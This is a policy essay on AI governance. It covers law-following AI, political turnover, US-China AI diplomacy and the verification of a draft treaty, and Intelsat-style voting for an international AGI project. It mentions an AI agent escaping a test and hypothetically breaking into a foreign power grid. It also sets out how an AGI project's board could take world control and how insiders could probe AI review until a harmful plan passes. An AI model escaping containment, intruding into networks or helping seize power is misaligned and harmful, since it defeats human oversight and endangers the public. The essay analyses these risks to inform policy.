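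Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the emergency power would start almost immediately. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the rest would begin in July 2028, six months before a new president took office. Legislators therefore have to consider how an administration they don't know would use the Act.

### China's system of self-supervision

China's leaders hold that the Communist Party should supervise itself, and they reject checks by independent courts or rival parties. In 1945 Mao Zedong told the educator Huang Yanpei that the Party would escape the decay of earlier dynasties by letting the people supervise the government. Xi Jinping has added what he calls a second answer, "self-revolution", in which the Party keeps finding and correcting its own faults.

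Collective leadership was China's main safeguard after Mao's death. Deng Xiaoping argued in 1980 that too much power had been in one person's hands. The Party's rules require committees to discuss and decide major questions. The most important committee is the Politburo Standing Committee, which now has seven members. The 1982 constitution limited presidents to two consecutive terms, and retirement customs later encouraged other leaders to step down on time.

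In March 2018 the National People's Congress abolished the term limit on China's presidency by 2,958 votes to 2. The direct legal effect was small, because Xi's power comes mostly from leading the Party and the military commission, and neither post had a fixed term limit. But leaders had come to hold all three posts together, so a leader who had to give up the presidency was under pressure to give up the other two. Xi began a third term as Party leader in 2022. His colleagues now have less reason to expect they will outlast him, which makes it riskier to disagree with him.

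Party discipline is a strong check on lower officials. The discipline authorities punished about 889,000 people in 2024. In a case directly relevant to automated government, officials in the city of Zhengzhou misused the health codes that controlled movement during the Covid-19 pandemic. In June 2022 they turned the codes of 1,317 bank customers red, which hindered the customers from protesting about their frozen savings. After a public outcry, the city's discipline commission punished five officials.

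The same system is much weaker against the top leader, because the investigators answer to the leadership. By the end of January 2026, they had investigated five of the six officers who joined Xi on the Central Military Commission in 2022. The charges may have been justified, but the investigations left hardly anyone on the commission who could question an order.

China's armed forces follow the principle that the Party commands the gun, yet the chairman of the Central Military Commission has final responsibility for military decisions. People can leave open whom to obey if the Party and the chairman disagree, but a military AI would need an order of priority. Putting the chairman above the Party's collective bodies would settle an old question about who holds final authority in one man's favour. Party elders and senior officials therefore have their own reasons to care whose instructions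 such systems follow, even if they have no interest in Western ideas about checks and balances.

Public resistance can also influence a government. Protests against strict Covid controls spread through Chinese cities in November 2022, and the government dropped most of the controls within weeks. Infections were already spreading and the economy was suffering, so the protests were probably only part of the reason. Officials with better automated surveillance might have prevented the protests.

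### When a new government inherits the system

Good records and clear procedures usually make officials more accountable, but a successor can also misuse them. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) models this problem formally. In the model, a government under pressure to save money adopts AI in its offices. Because the AI's answers are uncertain, officials set thresholds and review rules that turn each answer into a "pass" or a "flag". A new executive then takes over and may want to escape democratic limits.

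Peterson calls the boundary between what passes and what gets flagged the "alignment surface", a term unrelated to aligning an AI's goals. An honest government uses this boundary to catch mistakes, but a dishonest successor can keep revising and resubmitting a plan to find a version that passes. A standardised system gives more consistent answers than human reviewers, who might disagree with one another or leak the plan, so whatever the successor learns in one office is likely to work in others.

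In the model, the chance that the successor finds a damaging plan that passes review is 1 − exp(−(μ₀ + ηxs)). Here x is the share of government work that goes through AI review, s is how standardised the review is, η is how easily insiders can exploit it, and μ₀ is the risk that would exist anyway. Because x and s are multiplied, expanding AI review and standardising it at the same time is especially risky.

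The successor could also break the law openly. Standardised records make this harder, but each improvement helps less than the one before. The numbers below are invented to show how the two effects combine when x = 0.8, η = 1 and μ₀ = 0.05. They all apply to the case where an autocrat has already taken office.

| Standardisation (s) | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse that passes review succeeds | At least one succeeds |
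|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 5% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 36% | 49% |
| 1 | 15% | 57% | 64% |

Some standardisation makes the country safer, but too much leaves it slightly worse off than none. Safeguards that halved η would cut the total risk at full standardisation from 64% to 46%. Peterson suggests limiting how many versions of a plan officials can submit, separating the people who review plans from those who carry them out, and making it faster to challenge and reverse a decision.

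The damage may also outlast the pressure that caused it. In a budget crisis, a government might expand AI review quickly, before building the safeguards. A later democratic government could repair part of the system, but it would stop when further changes no longer seemed worthwhile, perhaps while the system was still easy to exploit.

These results follow from the model's assumptions, and nobody has tested them on real governments. Clearer rules might also leave a successor fewer ambiguous cases to exploit, and Peterson accepts that if the number fell fast enough, the harmful effect of standardisation would disappear. Still, in the model, records that help courts and journalists reduce the risk, while a predictable test that insiders can try repeatedly increases it. A reform can provide the records without allowing unlimited attempts at the test.

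### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI replaces officials who could refuse illegal orders, perhaps the AI should be able to refuse them too. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter propose designing AI agents to obey the law even when their users tell them to break it. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which would do anything for their masters that they could get away with. They are especially concerned about AI agents that work for the government, and suggest that the law could require these to be law-following before they are used.

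An AI that refused illegal orders would preserve some of the friction that human officials now provide. This also fits the Pentagon's stated demand in its dispute with Anthropic, to use Claude for any *lawful* purpose. But the Pentagon would have to accept the AI's view of what was lawful, and lawyers often disagree about that. An AI that refused whenever the law was uncertain could be useless in a crisis. A narrower rule would have it refuse only clear violations of important laws, much as soldiers must refuse manifestly illegal orders.

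Someone would still have to decide what counts as a clear violation. In 2002 lawyers in the US Justice Department approved interrogation methods that most people would call torture. An AI that deferred to the executive's own lawyers would have helped with the interrogations. If it used its own judgement instead, it could overrule an elected president. The AI might do better to predict how an independent court would rule and, in a close case, ask for a ruling before acting. Getting a ruling first is often possible for a welfare decision but rarely during an attack.

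A law-following AI also offers little protection where the ruler writes the law. In China, the Party controls the legislature and the courts, so such an AI might stop a local official from abusing health codes but would enforce a repressive national law. Even in a democracy, a leader with a loyal legislative majority could change the law before using the AI.

Peterson's model suggests a further problem, because copies of an AI, unlike soldiers, may all respond in the same way. A leader who could privately rephrase an order a thousand times might find a version that the AI accepted, and then give that version to every copy. Using several models from different suppliers would help, as would recording each refused request where officials could not delete it.

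A leader who controls the AI's weights could also retrain it to stop refusing. Outside auditors would therefore need to check which version the government was using, and the AI would need a way to report serious illegal orders to a court, an inspector general or a legislative committee. South Korea's reluctant soldiers delayed long enough for legislators to vote, so they did not have to defeat Yoon themselves. If an AI refused in secret, the leader might replace it before anyone else could intervene.

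## What could the United States and China agree on, and how would each verify it?

Judges, voters and reluctant soldiers can restrain their own government, but they can't prove to its rival that they will, so the rival needs an agreement it can check. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they have not agreed to limit what either builds.

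### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. Four days later, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). AI may have been only a small part of the visit, since *AI, trade, Taiwan and climate* (2026), a preview of the next summit, describes it as "surprisingly absent" from the May talks. An earlier dialogue, under President Biden, met only once, in Geneva in 2024. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai cites a Reuters report that trade negotiators now do most of the coordination on AI. They meet often, so they can discuss AI regularly, but they may be tempted to trade AI safety for tariff concessions.

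On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks, although Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen that issue (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Xi arrived in Washington three days later, and by the end of his visit the two governments had agreed on a regular dialogue and an incident channel. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

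Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's account of the year's diplomacy differs in several places.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
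|---|---|---|
| Dialogue agreed in September | On "super intelligence", next round by November | On "AI", next round in November |
| Channel agreed in September | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Military AI, after Shenzhen | Humans must be involved in major operations | Absent from the official summary |
| Global rules for AI | Opposed | Wanted |

The September wording comes from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both texts. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the name "super intelligence". The Chinese text, however, kept "AI". The difference matters little as long as both governments mean all kinds of AI.

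The gap on military AI matters more. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026), the official Chinese summary of the Shenzhen meeting, reports Xi's call for AI to always remain under human control but doesn't mention a military understanding. The omission leaves Beijing free to argue later that it promised less than Bessent described, though it doesn't show that China rejects his account. Bessent was also inconsistent, speaking of human involvement in "any military decisions" and then only of "major" actions. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would break the broader rule but perhaps not the narrower one. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government had explained by November 28 how the understanding would work.

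The United States and China openly disagree about global rules. In October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", as Xinhua reported in *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts* (2026). Trump opposed global regulation in Shenzhen (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already written that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China risks little by asking for global rules while the United States blocks them, so its position is weak evidence of what it would sign.

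Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they must still settle tariff cuts and a trade truce. Stan notes that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Any new step on AI in Miami would therefore probably be between the two countries alone.

### What the incident channel lacks

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident, or what either side should do after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

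If an American AI agent escaped from a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American servers. A call within the hour might prevent retaliation, but only if someone in Beijing answered and believed the caller. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

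A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a better precedent than their hotline because it specified both a trigger and a response. Each country had to notify the other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war, and had to try to make the weapon harmless. An AI version could require a warning whenever a model enters foreign networks without permission or someone steals a frontier model's weights. The country responsible would have to shut the model down and keep its logs.

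The victims of an intrusion have their own records, so the other country could check part of this for itself, though not for an incident confined to the laboratory. A government might also call a deliberate cyberattack an accident, and sharing the logs would make that lie harder to maintain.

The military understanding is much harder to verify. An observer can photograph a drone but can't see whether a person approved its target, and a software update could remove the approval step overnight. The two armed forces could explain their rules to each other and invite observers to exercises, but neither would learn for certain what the other would do in a war. The understanding is most likely to hold for nuclear weapons, because neither leader has much reason to let a machine control them.

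### The most detailed draft treaty

An agreement to limit AI development would need much more. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition and its Executive Council, which would hold political authority. A separate technical body would carry out inspections.

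The draft limits the FLOP used to train a model:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train a model freely.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would have to declare the training and let the technical body monitor it.
- Above 10^24, nobody could train a model at all. Further training of an existing model would have a lower limit, 10^23, because so many powerful models already exist.

OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020, so a run of that size would be legal under supervision. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24, three times the limit. The draft would therefore cap new training runs well below the current frontier, but people could keep using existing models that the coalition considered safe.

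Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared data centre under monitoring. This threshold fits the training limits. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get about 40% of that. Sixteen of them would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. But five such groups used together could reach 10^24 in a year, so the monitors would also have to look for small groups of chips secretly used for the same training run.

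The agreement would have no end date. A country could withdraw after a year's notice, but during that year it would have to help the technical body confirm that it could not build dangerous AI after it left. There is reason for such strict terms, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006. But a country that must give up the ability to build dangerous AI before leaving gains little by leaving, so the decision not to build it would be close to irreversible in practice, even though withdrawal is formally allowed.

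### Chip records and inspections

Verification would start with advanced chips, because few factories can make them. Inspectors could record each chip's serial number at the factory and again at the data centre. A diverted chip would be missing from the second record. This method is much weaker for the millions of chips already sold, including those smuggled into China. China would also have to open its chip factories to foreign inspectors.

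A small error in the count could be serious. If inspectors lost track of 1% of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's figure, the missing 28,000 could perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations in a year. That is 350 times the draft's limit and far more than the roughly 2 × 10^25 that Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4. The same problem would exist on the American side, where the total is larger.

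Chip records would also show each country how many chips the other can produce and who buys them, perhaps including its armed forces. Manufacturers already have much of this information, but there is no international register for it.

Inspectors at a declared data centre could count the chips and check how they are wired together, but they would learn little about what the chips were computing and nothing about undeclared sites. Under the 1987 missile treaty, Soviet and American inspectors spent 13 years watching the gates of each other's former missile plants, in Utah and in the Russian town of Votkinsk, so rivals can accept a permanent foreign presence. Inspecting undeclared sites is politically harder. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another, but none ever has.

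Visits like these need no new technology and could begin as soon as governments allowed them. They would also show inspectors the layout and weak points of buildings that their own country might want to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues treat such openness as stabilising, but a government that feared an attack might not.

### Power and satellites

A government can look for large data centres without its rival's permission. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed, Miller and colleagues, 2024) lists satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence among the methods that need little or no access. Epoch AI already uses satellite images and public permits to estimate the size of leading data centres.

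The 28,000 missing chips would need roughly 40 megawatts, as much as about 30,000 American homes. A new building with that much cooling equipment and its own power line might attract attention in open country. The chips would be much easier to hide beside a steelworks, or if they were split among 20 ordinary-looking sites using two megawatts each. More efficient chips will make hiding them easier still.

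Satellites can't show what a data centre is doing, because training a forbidden model and answering customers' questions can use the same building and about the same amount of electricity. However, satellite monitoring is the form of verification most ready for use, and it reveals little that a competent intelligence agency doesn't already know.

### Checks on the chips themselves

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025), a technical review for the research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent ways inspectors could find out what chips are computing. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people. The review concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI with these approaches, but some of the technology doesn't exist yet and some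 has never faced a determined attacker.

Yonadav Shavit proposed one of the basic verification methods in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would later give a record of the whole training run to inspectors, who would rerun randomly chosen pieces of it to check whether the results matched the snapshots.

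Random checks can detect forbidden training even if inspectors repeat only a small part of a data centre's work. Suppose a company secretly uses 5% of a data centre for forbidden training, and inspectors check 100 randomly chosen pieces of the data centre's work. Their chance of finding at least one forbidden piece is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. This assumes that the records cover every chip and that inspectors recognise forbidden work when they see it. The checks would not detect training on chips at a secret site.

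A simpler measure is to check where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded request and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server by cable. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional location software of this kind for its customers. Location checks can reveal that a chip has been smuggled, but they can't show whether it is being used for an illegal training run.

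Limits on the cables between chips could prevent large training runs without revealing any code, because training usually requires far more communication between chips than running a finished model does. But this difference is shrinking. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, a training method that matched ordinary training in their tests with about 500 times less communication.

A state that physically holds a chip can tamper with it. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors. The attack could also undermine Nvidia's protection for AI workloads. A national laboratory could presumably develop a stronger attack.

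Rivals would also suspect the monitors of spying. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including possible tracking or remote shutdown. Nvidia denied it had any back door. Monitoring could expose model weights, customers' secrets and military work. A sealed computer that both countries had inspected might read this data and report only "compliant" or "not compliant". From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and IAEA experts developed similar devices to check nuclear material without revealing warhead designs. They built prototypes but never used them to verify a treaty. Chip-level checks are the least ready part of the system, and the draft treaty's monitoring of large data centres depends heavily on them.

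### People who know about a secret project

Scientists and technicians could reveal projects that leave little trace in power records or chip counts. They are also the main way to detect forbidden research on better algorithms, because this research may need only a few chips. The draft treaty would protect whistleblowers and let the technical body interview researchers.

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that this method can expose a treaty violation, but that it can take many years. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, described its size after he defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force.

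Interviews could start without any new technology. They might expose trade secrets, and each government would worry that the other was using them to recruit spies. They would also work less well in China, where an engineer can less easily speak to a journalist or leave the country than in the United States. As AI does more of the research, fewer people in either country will know enough to report anything.

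### Cheating and better algorithms

No combination of these methods would catch everything, but defenders of a treaty can reply that a cheat has to avoid all of them for as long as the project takes. If five independent methods each had a 40% chance of detecting a secret project in a given year, the chance that at least one would succeed that year would be about 92%. In practice the chance would be lower, because the methods would not be fully independent. A site hidden well enough to escape satellites would probably also have carefully chosen staff and chips missing from the register.

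Monitors also have to detect a violation early enough for the other members to respond. A declared data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. Annual inspections would be useless against a government that decided to break the limit, so monitoring would have to be almost continuous and the other members would need a response ready. Baruch, by contrast, had counted on months of warning. Removing or disabling chips would give more warning, but it would also sacrifice the useful work those chips do.

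Better algorithms are a deeper problem because they reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP four years from now would achieve what takes 64 times as much today. The estimate's range of 5 to 14 months puts that multiple between about 11 and nearly 800.

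The draft treaty therefore restricts research into more efficient training and lets the coalition revise its thresholds. Progress might also be slower under a treaty that keeps models small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that many past gains depended on training at large scale, and that small models had improved far more slowly than earlier estimates implied. But enforcing a ban on research is much harder than counting machines, and governments would have to watch researchers closely to attempt it.

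Scher and colleagues consider their proposed agreement technically sufficient if governments had adopted it at the time of writing, but accept that advances in AI could weaken it. A year later, the models that people could keep running under it are considerably stronger and can do more of the prohibited research themselves. A treaty signed today would probably need tighter rules on the use of existing models, and those rules are harder to verify than limits on training.

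### Enforcement that concentrates power

The draft would let members take "protective actions" against a country that seemed to be building superintelligence. These could start with trade restrictions and, as a last resort, include sabotage or military force. If only two governments had the right to supervise the world's most powerful computers, they would be well placed to stay in charge of them. A government could also use the monitoring to learn what its own citizens were doing with AI. Baker and colleagues warn that verification needs safeguards against abuse and the concentration of power.

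Scher and colleagues mainly reply that the alternative may be extinction, which is even harder to reverse. Anyone who considers that risk very high should accept considerable danger from the enforcers. For everyone else, the details of enforcement matter more. Inspectors who can only count chips and rerun random segments of training have less power than inspectors who can read everything, and a technical body that reports to many countries is harder to capture than one that reports to two.

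A halt would also preserve the balance of power that existed when it began. American companies would keep stronger models than their Chinese competitors and several times as much compute to run them. Beijing could reasonably compare this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. Before signing, it might demand access to American models or limits on how much compute each country could use to run models. Washington would then have to give up part of its lead to get a treaty, which is roughly what Fearon's analysis of rising powers implies it should do.

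### Agreements that could come first

The United States and China could reach several agreements that would do more than an unstaffed hotline and need much less verification than a worldwide halt.

| Agreement | How each country could check it | Harm if the other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Share methods for testing and aligning models | Try them on its own models | Low |
| Warn of defined AI incidents | Victims' records and shared logs | Moderate |
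| Keep humans in control of nuclear launches | Published rules and exercises, with little certainty | Extreme, but there is little reason to cheat |
| Declare large data centres | Satellites, power data and occasional visits | Low |
| Wait between generations of frontier models | Monitoring inside data centres | High if the race is close |
| Halt training above 10^24 FLOP | Every method above, chip registers and limits on research | Possibly decisive |

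Sharing test methods looks like the best place to begin. A country can try a method without trusting whoever sent it, and it loses little by sharing its own, even if it gets nothing useful in return. Bessent expected the dialogue to cover pre-release testing of advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, also suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even these.

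Exchanging lists of large data centres would do more to prepare for a stronger treaty. The lists would not limit anything, but each government could compare the other's with its own satellite images and learn how honest the other had been. If a later agreement imposed limits, inspectors would already have years of records.

The first agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit strategic nuclear missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites for verification, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's. It limited missile launchers because satellites could count them. The two countries did not agree to extensive inspections on each other's territory until the INF Treaty of 1987. The 1972 agreement also shows the danger of limiting only what is easy to count. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries responded by fitting several.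 A limit on data centres could similarly push companies to put more effort into algorithms.

Fifteen years is also a long time to wait for inspectors if AI is advancing quickly. Weak agreements could even delay strong ones by letting leaders claim they have dealt with the problem, just as the White House Accord might delay a law. The best protection is to make each early agreement produce something a later one needs, such as a list of sites or a tested monitoring device.

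Governments needn't do all of this work themselves. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of American and Chinese experts who already meet at think tanks and universities to discuss the dangers they share. These experts could build a monitoring device together, install it in a small data centre that holds no secrets, and invite each country's best hackers to break it. There is a precedent from 1986, when an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences installed earthquake sensors near the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan to show that scientists could monitor a test ban from inside the country. Two years later, the American and Soviet governments measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

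## Who should have a vote: one country, a coalition or everyone?

An agreement between the United States and China would leave the other 191 UN members without a say over AI systems that could change life everywhere. This would matter most if the first project to build AGI became powerful enough to govern the world, because its internal voting rules would then work like a world constitution.

### How an AI project could become a government

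Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the governing board of an AGI project could gain unchecked power without anyone planning it. The project has to decide whose instructions the AI will follow, and the obvious choice is its own board. If the AGI then sets off an intelligence explosion, the board soon controls a superintelligence. The board might use the superintelligence to build an army very quickly, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone from building a rival system. The board could still give power back, for instance by publishing the model, but nobody could force it to.

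How likely this is depends on the speed, scale and concentration of the intelligence explosion. Progress would have to be too fast for rivals to catch up or intervene, and continue long enough to give the project an overwhelming advantage. The project would also have to do most of the work itself, without relying on outsiders who could demand a share of control in return for their help.

At present no project could build transformative AI alone. Any project would need chips from TSMC in Taiwan, and TSMC needs machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the equipment that prints the most advanced chips. This dependence would matter much less if AI could keep improving through better algorithms on chips the project already owned.

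Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and seize control. Nobody can do that to a government's project, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment until they got access to the model. They would find it harder to threaten a coalition that included most of the chip supply chain, so a coalition could be the hardest project to stop from outside even though it would have the most internal checks.

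### Four ways to run the project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) compares a coalition of democracies with three alternatives. The table combines the paper's main points with those from earlier sections.

| Model | Legitimacy | Feasibility | Risk of abuse | Effect on racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated private companies | Low, since they answer mainly to shareholders | High, since they already exist | Spread across several firms, unless one pulls ahead | Firms race one another |
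| One government's project | Limited to that country's voters | Fairly high if its leaders are alarmed | Very high if one leader captures it | Ends the race at home but may worsen it abroad |
| Coalition of democracies | Wider, but most of humanity is left out | Moderate at best | Partners can object, but the project has a monopoly | A longer lead leaves time for safety, but China may race harder |
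| UN-led body | Highest | Very low | Many members share control, including dictatorships | Could end the race if every power joined |

Forethought tentatively prefers a coalition. It worries that a UN project would stall in the Security Council, where five countries have a veto, and that a purely American project could end in dictatorship.

The choice between a coalition and private companies is harder. Forethought argues that company boards were never designed to govern political power, and that an AGI loyal to a chief executive could make that person a dictator. It also expects a government to take over any private project that gets close to AGI, probably in haste and without foreign partners. If so, designing a public project in advance would be better. But if regulators could keep several companies at about the same level, merging them would create the monopoly that makes a coup possible.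 Forethought acknowledges this worry and also fears that a slow international bureaucracy might handle dangerous AI badly.

### Intelsat's first decade

The coalition proposal is modelled on the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts Intelsat's history. In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first man in space. Two days later President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. Vice President Lyndon Johnson proposed landing on the Moon and building a global satellite network, and Kennedy announced both plans in May.

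The telephone company AT&T would probably have built a satellite network anyway, but mainly for rich countries. The US government wanted to reach poorer ones too, to win them over before they became communist. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global system with other nations. Telephone and telegraph companies owned half of it and public shareholders owned the rest. The president appointed three of its 15 directors.

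The United States kept the negotiations out of the UN because it feared that the Soviet Union would delay them and that developing countries would insist on one vote each. It negotiated instead with Western Europe, Canada, Australia and Japan. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but didn't have the technology, so they bargained as a bloc. In August 1964, two years after Congress acted, the governments signed interim agreements that founded Intelsat.

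A member's quota set both its investment and its votes, and depended on how much the member was expected to use the system. International telephone traffic provided the first estimates. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1%. New members could hold at most 17% between them, with everyone else's share shrinking in proportion, and the United States could never fall below 50.5%. (Those figures don't quite fit together, since 60.1% would have shrunk to 49.9%. A starting share of about 61% would fit.)

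The United States could therefore block any decision, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes as well as its own, which meant winning over at least one European country. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not stop them. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

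Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered the whole world by 1969. The interim agreements required the United States to call a conference that year to negotiate definitive terms. The members agreed on a text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973. It capped the American share of votes at 40%, took management away from COMSAT after a transition, and created an assembly in which each country had one vote. Members could also set up separate regional systems, which the interim terms had ruled out.

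American negotiators had expected to lose influence, but accepted this in return for a quick agreement and control over the early choices, above all the use of satellites that stay above one point on the Equator. These satellites needed simpler ground stations, which suited poor countries and the American armed forces. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. Its members privatised it in 2001, after competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables had made it less important.

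### How AGI differs from satellites

The commitment problem also causes the most serious weakness in the analogy. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could expect to bargain from a stronger position later. A lead in AGI might grow instead. By the time the interim terms ran out, the leading country might no longer need its partners, and they would have no way to make it keep its promise to renegotiate.

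Military uses also matter more for AGI than they did for Intelsat. The armed forces built separate satellite systems for their secrets and left Intelsat to carry telephone calls and television. An AGI that can design a medicine can probably help to design a weapon too, so it would be harder to share the civilian capability while withholding the military one. A spy could also copy a model, which isn't possible with a satellite. A comment on the forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests that the difficulty of stopping a multilateral project's technology from spreading might be enough to rule out such a project. More partners would mean more people to bribe and more buildings to guard, although a purely national project would have spies too.

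Some of the differences between Intelsat and AI favour a coalition. The United States could have built the satellites alone, but for AI it needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. That gives its allies more to bargain with than they had in 1964. It could also slow the talks, because Europe's weakness was one reason the Intelsat negotiations went quickly.

### What a share of the votes is worth

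A country's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. Suppose a project has three members, A with 52% of the votes, B with 30% and C with 18%.

| Share needed to pass | Who can pass a decision | Who can block one |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | A alone | A alone |
| Two-thirds | A with either B or C | A alone, or B and C together |
| 75% | A with B | A alone, or B alone |
| 85% | All three together | Any one of them |

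A member can dictate if its own share reaches the threshold, and it can block if the others can't reach the threshold without it. Raising the threshold from two-thirds to 75% makes C powerless, even though it looks like extra protection for small members. A and B can then pass anything without C, and nothing can pass without both of them, so C's vote never changes the result.

Forethought's plan, "Intelsat for AGI", would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight would share 15%. The plan would reserve 10% for all countries in good standing and sell the remaining 23% to later members, including companies. Members would vote in proportion to their equity, except for companies, which would have no vote.

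The United States could make routine decisions alone. Major ones, such as what rules the AI must follow or when to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need the support of five other founders, and any four founders could block a major decision. The reasoning in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is that allies could get most of the benefits of an international project by having real influence over a small number of decisions.

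Without the founders' rule, the United States could become able to take even major decisions alone. If companies bought 22 of the 23 percentage points on sale, and only equity with votes counted, it would hold 52 of the remaining 78 points, which is exactly two-thirds. Forethought's draft treaty text leaves the rule out.

Votes also need to be enforceable. The plan would put half the project's computing power outside the United States, give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches, and split the encrypted weights so that unlocking them would take two-thirds of the founders. These measures might stop a sudden seizure of the project. They would be less reliable against a host government that had prepared for months, because it would physically control half the machines and could try to copy the weights while they were in use.

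*Voting Rules in International Organizations* finds all the major voting systems unsatisfactory in some way and suggests quadratic voting, in which the cost of votes rises with the square of the number bought. One vote costs 1 and ten votes cost 100, so a small country could save up to stop the decision that threatened it most. But a great power could get around the rising cost by having its allies buy votes too. Ten allies that each spent 10 would cast about 32 votes in total, while one country that spent 100 would cast only ten.

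### Digital citizens and future people

Voting by population could fail badly if countries could create digital citizens, even though it seems fairer than voting by wealth. Suppose one country has 300 million people, another has 100 million, and each person has one vote. The smaller country starts creating digital citizens, doubling its population every month. After two months it has 57% of the votes. After six it has about 96%, unless its rival has started doing the same.

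Forethought therefore recommends fixing each country's weight in advance, so that no country can gain votes by creating more voters. It also rejects one vote per country, under which about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought acknowledges that fixed weights may start out roughly fair but would increasingly under-represent a country whose population grew for ordinary reasons. India is similarly under-represented on the UN Security Council, whose permanent seats date from 1945.

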